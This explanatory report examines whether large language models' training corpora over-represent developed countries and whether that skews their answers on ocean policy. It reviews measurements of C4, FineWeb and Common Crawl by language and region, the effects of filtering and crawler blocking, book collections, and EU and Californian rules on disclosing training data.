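# Over-representation of developed countries in the training data of large language models, and its effect on policy answers

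## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and draft new ones. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on such models. Most of the text comes from the web, and people in wealthy countries wrote a large share of it. Diplomats and officials now ask these programs policy questions, and some researchers suspect that the answers lean toward the views of wealthy countries as a result.

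In *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*, Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024) wrote that training data likely "skews to over-represent the viewpoints of developed countries", since those countries "have produced the most online content". On ocean questions, they added that marine research is expensive and that mostly institutions in developed countries can afford it. They made this argument about UN negotiations. They had built a chatbot that answers questions about the high seas treaty, the 2023 UN agreement on marine biodiversity outside any country's jurisdiction, and some of them had watched delegates at the UN use ChatGPT to draft statements and do background research.

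The evidence from Ziegler and colleagues supported the claim only as "likely". They reported that the companies behind GPT, Bard and Llama, then the most popular models, kept their training data secret, so they reasoned from who writes the web. They did not measure the training text or how often their chatbot's answers were biased. Later statements are firmer. In *Leveraging Technological Equity*, a University of Rhode Island account of the version published in *npj Ocean Sustainability* in 2025, co-author Yoshitaka Ota describes the publication as grounds for saying "we know that this technology is biased". *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats it as settled that most commercial models train mainly on English and Western-centric web text, and cites the last model whose developer published the mix. Neither adds a measurement of current models' training data.

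### From text to answer

Developers start with a corpus, the text they will train the model on. Most draw at least part of it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the archive is not a random sample of the web, because its crawler started from a list of addresses that volunteers supplied in 2008 and follows links from there. Developers then filter out duplicates, spam and abuse. The same survey reports that filters that use Wikipedia as the standard for good writing tend to keep text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, but this finding is about areas and may not apply to countries.

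Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the word that follows and slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make that word likelier next time. Across trillions of words, a phrase that recurs a million times changes those connections far more than one that occurs twice, which is why the share of text from developed countries could matter.

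A pretrained model continues text fluently but answers questions poorly. In post-training, developers train it further on sample questions with good answers and on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. The number of people involved can be small. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build one public dataset of these judgments.

Users rarely deal with a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and access to the web. Many systems use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The high seas treaty chatbot used retrieval, with ChatGPT answering from passages in a database of treaty documents. The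 prompt is everything the model receives at that moment, including instructions from the system's designer that the user may never see.

A slanted answer can therefore have several causes. Ziegler and colleagues list the underlying model, the document database and the design of the prompt as separate sources of bias. If a chatbot with such a database describes a treaty too favorably, the cause may be the official documents it retrieved rather than its training data.

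### The steps of the argument

For a lopsided corpus to tilt policy answers, five things have to be true.

1. People and institutions in developed countries wrote more of the text than a stated yardstick would give them.
2. That text carries those countries' viewpoints on the policy in question.
3. Pretraining passes the viewpoints on to the model.
4. Post-training and retrieval do not remove them.
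5. The user gets a different answer from the one that a balanced corpus would have produced.

Each condition looks plausible, but it is less likely that all of them are true. If five independent conditions each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

Anyone who claims that a training corpus over-represents developed countries has to say what a balanced corpus would be, for example one that represents countries in proportion to population or one that represents them equally. India has roughly ten thousand times the population of the Pacific state of Kiribati, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. A corpus that matched world population perfectly would contain almost nothing from small island states, which are among the countries with the most at stake in ocean policy.

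People probably most often take for granted that text written in developed countries expresses those countries' views. Ziegler and colleagues' paper is a counterexample. Researchers at institutions in Seattle and at an Australian university wrote it, in English, and it recounts the criticism that the high seas treaty is a neocolonial instrument serving wealthy powers. If a crawler collected the paper, it would increase the share of text from developed countries while also adding an argument from the developing countries' side. How common such texts are is an empirical question that counting web addresses cannot settle.

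Research on a related subject provides direct evidence on whether models adopt the positions in their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the open training data of three model families and classified their stance on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. They then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data (r = 0.88), in most cases before any post-training. However, the study concerns left-right politics in mostly English text, and a correlation cannot show that the documents caused the models' stances.

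*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes the causal part of the claim. Models from the United States, Europe and China all fell in the self-expression half of a map of cultural values, and a model that its developers had post-trained on Arabic text did not move toward Arab values. The paper attributes these results more to the survey, which had ten questions and was in English, than to the training data. The warning about surveys is fair, but the Arabic model is weaker evidence against the claim than it appears, because the Arabic text was added after pretraining. If later text cannot reverse the effects of earlier text, the model would not be expected to move toward Arab values.

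The claim also depends on whether later stages, such as post-training and retrieval, can undo a lean in the pretraining data. In the one model family whose post-training data Ceron and colleagues could examine, the stances survived post-training. But that data leaned left even more heavily than the pretraining corpus, so the result is weak evidence of what post-training in the opposite direction might achieve. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval by putting questions about 1,901 recent events to three search engines and to four models with web search switched on. When someone searched from the country concerned and in its language, domestic outlets made up only 41.3% of the news sources that the search engines returned. That share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the models, so web search did not make up for the lack of local sources.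 The models were small or have since been superseded, and news coverage is quite different from treaty texts.

The last condition involves comparing the model with a version of it trained on a balanced corpus, which usually does not exist. Researchers can instead compare the model's answers with positions that governments have put on record. Some questions also have only one correct answer, regardless of who wrote the training data. For example, the high seas treaty enters into force 120 days after the sixtieth ratification.

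### What "skewed" can refer to

Writers on this subject treat four properties of a page as interchangeable: its language, the country that hosts it, the country it is about, and the party whose position it expresses. The claim concerns only the last, which is the hardest to observe.

Suppose a Pacific island government publishes a statement in English, on a website hosted in Virginia, that companies should pay into a common fund whenever they collect genetic samples from the deep sea. The statement gives the island government's position, but a count by language would classify it as English, a count by host would assign it to the United States, and a count by subject would assign it to no country, since the high seas belong to none. Similarly, a Paris consultancy's report on Senegalese fisheries is about Senegal but may contain only the consultancy's views.

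Researchers rely on the first two properties because software can detect them. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that no data exist on where the texts in Common Crawl originate. The usual substitute is a count of where the pages in one filtered version are hosted, which does not directly show where the texts came from. Kerche and colleagues were more thorough, but they still had to infer an outlet's country from its web suffix, then its registration record, then its readers' location, before checking the 500 largest news sites by hand.

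Language can also mislead about which countries a dataset represents. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, catalogued over 13,000 records of datasets from language-technology research and noted separately which country's people each one represents and where its makers work. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of the country links among French-language records, so more French does not necessarily mean more of francophone Africa. Of 62 countries with enough records to compare, 39 appear mostly in datasets that institutions elsewhere produced. For Egypt, only 11% of the records involved an Egyptian institution. Nwatu and colleagues could not establish any represented country for 74% of all records. This would be even harder for a pretraining corpus, which is much larger and less well documented than these research datasets.

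### Error, omission and stance

"Biased" is an equally loose word for what comes out at the other end. Three invented exchanges show what it can cover.

If a fisheries officer in Kiribati asks how far from shore the country may control fishing and a model answers 12 nautical miles, the model has made a factual error, because the law of the sea allows 200.

Suppose a delegate asks a language model to summarize what governments want on benefit-sharing, the rules for dividing the gains from marine genetic resources. If the model describes the European and American proposals but leaves out the African ones, the summary is incomplete even if every sentence is true.

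A minister's adviser asks a language model whether a company that develops a drug from a deep-sea sponge should have to share its profits. The model's answer is that voluntary sharing is best, because compulsory payments would discourage research. This is a stance, because it gives one side's case in the tone of neutral advice.

The line between omission and stance can blur, since an answer that leaves out every objection to a treaty ends up praising it. The distinction still matters because the causes can differ. Sparse text about a country is enough to produce errors about it, regardless of who wrote that text. A stance depends on the balance of arguments in the text, and the position of a country with extensive web coverage can still be outnumbered. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) groups two of the effects together when it says that models omit or hallucinate (make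 up) concepts from under-represented regions. An official can catch an invented fact by checking the treaty, but has to know already what is missing to catch an omission.

### Who counts as developed

UN negotiations rely on the distinction between developed and developing countries, yet the UN has never defined it. *Trade and Development Foresights 2026*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), repeats the standard disclaimer that the UN system has "no established convention" for the two terms. The United Nations' *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* notes that many of the UN's development targets refer to developing countries, although there is no agreed way to identify them. The high seas treaty (the BBNJ Agreement) also uses these terms without an agreed definition. According to *Intergenerational and Intra-generational Equity Under the BBNJ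 Agreement*, the treaty requires developed countries to provide money and technical help and entitles developing ones to support, with particular regard for the least developed countries and small island states. "Least developed country" is the most clearly defined of these groups. The Committee for Development Policy's *The role of country groupings for development* (2014) describes it as a category that the General Assembly officially recognises, with clear criteria for entry and exit.

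In practice, UN bodies keep working lists of developed and developing countries, and the developing group is very mixed. The UN's *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* classes China, Singapore, Fiji and Kiribati all as developing. China runs a large distant-water fishing fleet, while Kiribati earns much of its revenue by selling foreign fleets access to its waters, so there is little reason to expect them to want the same rules. Developed countries also disagree among themselves. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, under which the high seas treaty was adopted, while the European Union and Japan belong to it.

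Developing countries also differ in how much they contribute to the corpus. In Nwatu and colleagues' catalogue, institutions in China contributed to about 75% of the records that represent China, compared with 60% for the United States and 22% for Nigeria. The claim that developing countries write little of the text may therefore hold for Nigeria or Kiribati but not for China. Anyone who reports a lean toward "developed countries" needs to name the states whose positions they compared.

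## How far do web and book corpora lean toward wealthy countries?

The argument first requires that people and institutions in developed countries wrote a larger share of the text than their share of world population. Researchers have tested this mostly indirectly, by counting pages by language, server location or web-address ending. In the geographic counts, African countries fall far below their share of world population. The counts differ widely on the United States, and in one of them North America also falls below its population share.

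### Language

*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* reports that Common Crawl's November 2025 release, CC-MAIN-2025-47, was 42.08% English, followed by Russian at 6.48%. Common Crawl calculates these shares with a program that can recognise 160 languages, and up to three on one page. The published table counts only the main language of each page, so a ministry's English page with a few paragraphs of Swahili counts as English. Roughly a fifth of the world's people speak English, most of them as a second language, so the English share of the archive is a little over twice the share of people who speak it.

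Surveys of the wider web put English's share at anywhere from 22% to about 50%. W3Techs (2026), which counts whole websites, found English on 49.7% of those whose language it could identify. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found 50.5% for the million most visited sites, followed by Japanese at 6.2%. The low figure, 22% of pages on a million popular sites, comes from *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, which designed its program to allow for sites in several languages. If an airline's site opens in English and offers twenty translations, a survey that looks only at the home page would record an English site, while one that counts every translation would find only about 5% of its pages in English. Common Crawl's own figure is the most relevant to a training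 corpus because it measures the pages that the crawler collects.

English, Spanish and French are each spoken in both rich and poor countries, so these figures don't show how much text comes from each group. Russian, which ranks second, is the main language of Russia, which UN economists class as an economy in transition, neither developed nor developing.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) estimated which countries appear in image captions for everyday things such as houses, roads and flags. English captions over-represented the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries. Japan appeared most often in Japanese captions. Adding text in a language that people speak mainly in one country therefore probably adds text about that country. English is harder to interpret because dozens of countries use it and a few dominate. The estimates also cover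 only what the pictures are about, not who wrote the captions.

### Where the servers are

Google made the C4 corpus from a single Common Crawl snapshot, taken in April 2019, and used it to train its T5 model. C4 holds 365 million English pages and about 156 billion words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 175,000 of its web addresses at random and looked up the country of each server. The United States hosted 51.3% of the pages, roughly 12 times its share of the world's population (about 4%).

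Dodge and colleagues wrote that India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. That is about 1.7% of the sample, or a tenth of India's share of world population. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* treats the 3.4% as India's share of the whole corpus, which would double the ratio to about a fifth, but Dodge and colleagues' wording supports the lower figure.

On the same reading, Pakistan had 0.06% as many pages as the United States (about 54 out of 175,000), Nigeria 0.03% (about 27) and the Philippines 0.1% (about 90). Dodge and colleagues chose these countries, along with India, because they have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. C4's restriction to English could therefore explain a lack of pages from China or Brazil, but it cannot explain why these countries are nearly absent.

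Hosting could explain part of the lean toward wealthy countries, since many sites use servers abroad. For example, an Indonesian teacher's blog on Blogspot, which Google owns, counts as American. Blogspot is among the three most common sites in Common Crawl. Large sites also keep copies in several countries and send each visitor to a nearby one, so a lookup from an American university can find an American server for a site whose owners are elsewhere.

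These errors mostly run in one direction, because organisations around the world rent American servers and few American organisations rent servers in Nigeria. The true ratio is therefore probably below 12 for the United States and above 0.1 for India. But the errors are unlikely to reverse the result. If half of the pages on American servers came from other countries, the United States would still have about six times its population share. Nigeria would need nearly 5,000 pages in the sample to match its population share, about 180 times as many as Dodge and colleagues found.

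Some parts of C4 have a known origin, and they lean the same way. The .gov domain, reserved for governments in the United States, is among the 25 largest top-level domains in the corpus. American military sites contributed 33.9 million words, compared with 1.2 million from the British armed forces and defence ministry. This is one of the few cases where researchers can count text by whose position it expresses, although military sites publish a lot besides policy.

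The largest single website in C4 is Google's patent search. Dodge and colleagues sorted about 90,700 of its patents by the office that handled them, and the US office accounted for 78%. China's office accounted for 2.5% (2,283 patents) and Mexico's for 138 patents. Foreign companies also file patents in the United States, so the US share overstates American authorship, but probably by much less than server locations do.

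Text from different places can also differ in content, which bears on the argument's second condition, that text carries its country's viewpoint. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention Jewish or Arab people. Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was only 4.5 percentage points in articles from *The New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. Al Jazeera is one of the 25 largest sites in C4, so the corpus does contain prominent sources from outside the West. These word counts measure tone toward groups of people, not support for a government's position on an issue such as a treaty.

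### What a web address gives away

Many countries have their own web-address ending, such as .ke for Kenya or .fr for France. Common Crawl publishes a running count of these endings by continent, updated to 2026. About 45% of its pages have an ending tied to a continent. Another 45% use .com or .net, which anyone anywhere can register. The table below compares each continent's share of the first group with its rough share of population.

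| Continent | Share of pages with a continental ending | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 65.6% | 9% | about 7 |
| Oceania | 3.3% | 0.6% | about 6 |
| South America | 6.6% | 5% | 1.2 |
| North America | 3.5% | 7.5% | 0.5 |
| Asia | 19.7% | 59% | 0.3 |
| Africa | 1.3% | 19% | 0.07 |

By this measure, North America's share of the crawl is half its share of the world's population, which is implausible given the C4 result. Americans rarely use their national ending, .us, and register .com addresses instead. Common Crawl also lists .edu and .gov separately from the continents. The table therefore can't be used to measure the United States' share. It is better for comparing places where national endings are common, and it shows a wide gap between Europe and Africa. Some of that gap may also be an artefact, if African organisations choose .com more often than European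 ones do.

The balance is shifting slowly. Between 2017 and 2026, the share of pages on African country domains doubled from 0.30% to 0.61%, and the share on Asian ones rose from 5.13% to 8.89%. The share on .com and .net fell from 61% to 45% over the same period, so some of the rise may come from people choosing different addresses.

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to do better in *FineWeb-CLaR* by combining the ending of the web address with other clues. They worked on FineWeb, an English corpus filtered from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, which together contain 30.9 billion documents.

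They first built a lookup table of websites by sampling Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026 and giving each record points for the country it indicated. A page with a .fr address got 3 points for France if its code and server were both set to French for France. A national domain ending with no other evidence got 2 points, and a marker such as "/uk/" in the middle of a .com address got 1.5. A .com page whose only clue was the server's language setting got none, because servers often fill in that setting by default. Adding up the points gave about 1.3 million entries, each for a website or a section of one. An entry got the top confidence rating if it had at least 20 points, at least 90% of them for one country, from at least three separate crawls.

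A program then checked the address of every document, but not its text. It looked first for an explicit country setting in the address, then for a match in the table, then for other country markers, and used the national ending only if those checks failed. This last step ignored endings that have become popular worldwide, such as .io and .tv. That was sensible, but .tv belongs to Tuvalu, so the program could not recognise that small island state's sites by their ending.

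The method assigned a region to 25.61% of the documents in the full collection, and it did much worse on English documents than on others. Al Ghussin and colleagues had earlier run it on all of the FineWeb-2 documents and a small sample of the English ones, and it placed 54.63% of that combined set. The full collection added 25.4 billion English documents, and subtracting the earlier totals from the full ones shows that the method placed only about 19% of these. English text makes up more than four-fifths of the full collection and matters most for comparing the United States with India or Nigeria, but it is also the hardest to place.

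To check the labels, the researchers took 1,000 addresses at each confidence level. They compared the assigned region with the server's location and with the locale the page declares, for example "English, United Kingdom".

| Confidence of the label | Same as server location | Same as declared locale | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21.9% | 41.4% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 19.8% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
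| Low | 17.1% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
| Address markers or ending only | 37.8% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

The percentages cover only pages that had the relevant signals available. Al Ghussin and colleagues do not treat them as error rates, because a page has no single correct country. An Egyptian recipe site might have a .com address, a server in France and a declared locale of Egypt. Agreement this low is still a reason for caution about every count in this section. Using server location instead of the address-based label would change the country of most pages, including about four in five of those with the most trusted labels.

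Among the documents that the method could locate, the best-covered region has over a hundred times as much text as the worst-covered. The largest group is English documents from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion, or about 19 per resident. Middle Africa, which runs from Chad to Angola and has some 200 million people, has 20.5 million English documents, or about one for every ten people. Documents in its other main languages add just 1.6 million. Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, has 546 documents.

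Britain's lead over the United States is almost certainly an artefact of .com addresses, so the British total does not represent the richest countries in general. The total for Middle Africa may even be too high. English is a minority language in most of the region, and for years a company gave away addresses with the endings of Gabon and the Central African Republic to anyone in the world. Some of the English pages counted for the region probably have no connection with Africa.

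The corpus has 719 million English documents from Oceania, but this total combines Australia and New Zealand with the Pacific island states. The region's other main languages account for about 309,000 documents, less than 1% of its total. These figures do not show whether the corpus contains anything written by people in Kiribati.

Text labelled as coming from a region may include little from local sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region. In 34% of them, more than half of the sampled documents came from one website. In 83 combinations, all the sampled documents came from a single site, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations. Their paper does not give shares by country. Others could calculate these from the released labels, but three-quarters of the documents were not assigned a location, so the result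 would not establish how far the United States leads.

### What filters remove

Common Crawl seems to match the popular web fairly closely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from its September 2025 crawl and found a mix of languages and subjects much like that of the million most visited sites, with more German and less pornography. The biggest sites tend to be under-represented because Common Crawl's software limits its requests to avoid overloading them.

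Filtering makes a much larger difference. The English part of the snapshot behind C4 held about 1.4 trillion words, of which 11% remain in the finished corpus. Google's filters dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences or any word from a list of obscene terms.

That last rule removed about 30 million pages. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 of them by subject and found that only 31% were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The rule removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Of the remaining documents, 97.8% fell into the White-aligned category.

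This is good evidence that a crude filter can remove some groups' writing far more often than others'. But the program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets matched with United States census data, and it has no category for Nigerian or Indian English. The finding therefore concerns minorities within one wealthy country. The number of Nigerian pages removed by the same filters is unknown. C4 also kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be in English. This rule could easily exclude a Filipino forum where people switch between English and Tagalog, but Dodge and colleagues did not test that.

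Newer filters score quality more directly. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, its developers had a language model score half a million passages for educational value, then trained a smaller program to score the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022 would pass this filter, compared with 8.3% of earlier text. If the model learned to recognise educational writing from American textbooks, the filter would raise the American share, much as filters modelled on Wikipedia favour wealthy urban areas. Comparing pass rates for Kenyan and American school sites would be an inexpensive test of this.

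### Publishers who block crawlers

Site owners can ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. In 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited sites barred Common Crawl. News outlets are stricter. Of the 3,668 that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked, 34.2% barred OpenAI's main crawler. The share was 55.4% among those outlets rated highly factual by a ratings site.

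News sites in wealthy countries have been the most likely to block AI crawlers, which on its own should make new corpora less dominated by those countries' newspapers. At the end of 2023, 79% of the most widely used news sites in the United States blocked OpenAI's crawlers, against 20% in Mexico and in Poland, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. More recent figures from two developing countries are also fairly low. In Brazil, 7.2% of news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in November 2025, according to Commbox's *The Protocol Gap*, and in South Africa 30.4% of 263 sites did in May 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*. The comparison is rough because the Reuters Institute looked at only 15 leading outlets in each country, while the Brazilian and South African counts include many small ones, which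 block less often.

Older data and licensing deals weaken this effect. Developers still have text collected before sites blocked crawlers. Over 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu comes from pages that sites now bar Common Crawl from collecting. Some publishers also sell access to text that they block crawlers from taking. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, which they attribute to licensing deals. All four are in wealthy countries. A developer that pays for such deals could get more of the wealthy countries' press than the open web would supply.

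Newspapers that leave web corpora may also be replaced by sources other than newspapers from developing countries. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 text, the share from outlets rated highly factual fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan outlets rose. The published figures are not broken down by country, so they don't show whether the share from Brazilian or South African journalism grew.

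### Books

Books make up a substantial share of most known training mixes, though a smaller one than web pages. Dodge and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, drew 60% of its training text from filtered Common Crawl and 8% from each of two book collections. OpenAI called the collections Books1 and Books2 and never published a list of their titles.

The best-documented pirated collection is Books3, which contains about 197,000 ebooks and circulated openly until 2023. That year the journalist Alex Reisner identified the titles and publishers of most of them and reported the results in *The Atlantic*. Penguin Random House and its imprints published more than 30,000, HarperCollins 14,000 and Macmillan 7,000. These three publishers, all with headquarters in New York, supplied over a quarter of the collection. However, the location of a publisher's headquarters is a poor guide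 to where an author is from. The Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, for example, publishes with imprints of two of the three.

Court records describe much larger sources. According to a federal judge's June 2025 order in a case against Anthropic, the company downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror, shadow libraries that offer copyrighted books without permission. Library Genesis grew out of Russian collections and holds many books in Russian, so its mix of languages probably differs from that of Books3.

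Open collections are easier to inspect. Harvard's library released *Institutional Books*, a collection of nearly a million out-of-copyright volumes, in 2025. They cover about 250 languages, but English, German and French are the most common. Counting languages doesn't show who wrote the books. Colonial officials, missionaries and travellers wrote much of what European publishers printed about Africa and the Pacific before 1930, so adding text about those places from such a collection would not necessarily add text by the people who live there.

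Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of any of these book collections by the authors' country. The claim that wealthy countries dominate them is therefore based on their publishers and languages. It is very likely true of Books3, but there is no ratio to compare with those for C4.

### Ocean science

Records of deep-sea dives offer the clearest support for Ziegler and colleagues' point about the cost of marine research. In *How Little We've Seen* (2025), Bell and colleagues compiled records of about 44,000 deep-sea dives since 1958 that produced images or direct observations of the seafloor. The United States, Japan, New Zealand, France and Germany conducted 97% of them. These five high-income countries together have less than 8% of the world's population. Over 65% of the observations took place within 200 nautical miles of the United States, Japan or New Zealand.

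The records cover public expeditions better than those of oil and mining companies, and dives are only one way to study the deep sea. But the majority is so large that only an extremely large number of missing records could overturn it. Even the leading countries seem to know little about the area that the high seas treaty governs, since most of the dives were near their own coasts. Bell and colleagues estimate that people have seen less than 0.001% of the deep seafloor.

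Scientific publishing as a whole is less one-sided. UNESCO's *Global Ocean Science Report 2020* found that technical capacity for marine research remains very unequal, but that the number of publications was growing fastest in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. China accounts for much of that growth, so ocean science papers could appear fairly evenly split between developed and developing countries even if almost none came from Kiribati or Senegal.

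Patents relate more closely to the treaty's disputes over benefit-sharing. In *Corporate Control and Global Governance of Marine Genetic Resources* (2018), Blasiak and colleagues traced patents that include genetic sequences from marine species. Companies and institutions in ten countries had registered 98% of the sequences, while those in 165 countries had registered none. Patents are also the largest source of text in C4, so a corpus like it may well contain the patent holders' descriptions of these discoveries.

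Web corpora also include research papers. The open-access publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer are all among the 25 largest sites in C4. Nobody appears to have measured, for any training corpus, how much of that text concerns the ocean or which countries its authors work in. Most of it, such as a paper describing the sponges of a seamount near Hawaii, would take no side on the treaty anyway. The likelier effect of the imbalance is that a model has much more to draw on about the seafloor near Hawaii than near Kiribati.

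## What can be learned about training data that companies do not disclose?

The corpora that researchers have measured, such as C4 and FineWeb, are public, but the training data for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is not. Most leading developers now publish a short summary of their training data because European law requires it, but the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give any country's share of the text. Outsiders can estimate the mix of languages or show that a model learned from a particular kind of text, but they cannot work out country shares from these findings.

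### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form, which has three parts. The first identifies the model and describes the data in general terms. The second covers sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, pages the company crawled, user data, AI-generated text and anything else. The third covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The form applies to both pretraining and post-training data, but companies do not have to describe documents that a system retrieves while answering, such as those in a treaty chatbot's database.

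Only a few fields in the European Commission's template for training data summaries help show which countries the text comes from. Companies have to describe the languages in the data, with a focus on the EU's official ones, but not how much text there is in each. They should mention national or regional characteristics where relevant and easy to obtain. For pages they crawled themselves, they should describe the geography of the content and list the top 10% of websites by amount of material collected. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so its websites do not go on the list. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources.

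The instructions for reporting websites are ambiguous. The form asks for a list of names, but the accompanying notice refers to that list "in a summarised narrative form". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, added that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all content together, and that such vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less.

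The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California has a similar but looser law, AB 2013, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" that covers twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets and the dates of collection. None of the twelve concerns language or geography. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that stopped well short of details about specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Elon Musk's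 company xAI is challenging the law. A federal judge refused to block it temporarily, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### What companies have published

Few companies published the required summaries of their training data before the Commission could fine them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document in a similar format, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that the same researchers run from Trinity College Dublin, listed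 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance.

The summaries for three leading models and one open model show how much the answers differ. The leading models are GPT-6 Astra, covered by OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026); Claude Opus 5, covered by Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026); and the Gemini 3 Pro family, covered by Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The open model is Apertus 1.5, covered by the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

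| Developer | Main text datasets named | Languages | Websites crawled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Common Crawl | "Strong English coverage", EU languages and others | Types of site, including "region-specific portals" |
| Anthropic | Common Crawl | Seven examples, no shares | Types of site, "from a range of different countries" |
| Google | None | "Representative of the internet in general" | Sectors, such as government and research |
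| Swiss National AI Institute | FineWeb-2 and several others, with links | Over 1,000, in proportion to their presence on the web | Crawlers used, but no sites described |

A list of languages is a poor guide to how much training data comes from rich or poor countries. Anthropic lists Basque, Breton and Korean among the languages with less text, and all three are spoken mainly in wealthy countries. Google's phrase suggests that its data shares the web's imbalance, although the company does not say how it measured this. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that the company filtered the data for quality and safety, which could raise or lower the share from developed countries.

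The answers about size don't help much either. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swiss institute chose the largest band, more than 10 trillion tokens, and only the institute gave a figure, 17 trillion. xAI also chose the top band for Grok 4.5. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that such bands often group very different models together.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that, in the 38 summaries assessed, no company named the websites it crawls, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not give the version. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out both details. The closest thing to a national breakdown comes from SpeakLeash, a Polish project whose summary for its Bielik model mentions Polish and EU legal texts and Wikipedia pages in Silesian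 and Kashubian. Such detail is easier to give for a model built for one country.

Apertus has no country breakdown of its training data, but others could produce one because the datasets are public. Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled one of them, FineWeb-2, by region. Anyone could combine those labels with the Swiss institute's filtering code to estimate where the pages left after filtering came from, although the labels are unreliable and cover only some of the documents.

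The Dublin researchers grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Chinese developers did no better on the whole. DeepSeek-V4, for example, received a D+ on both. Small open projects received the best grades. The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a summary can score well without revealing where the text came from. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored well partly because it used only licensed data, for which the form requires little detail.

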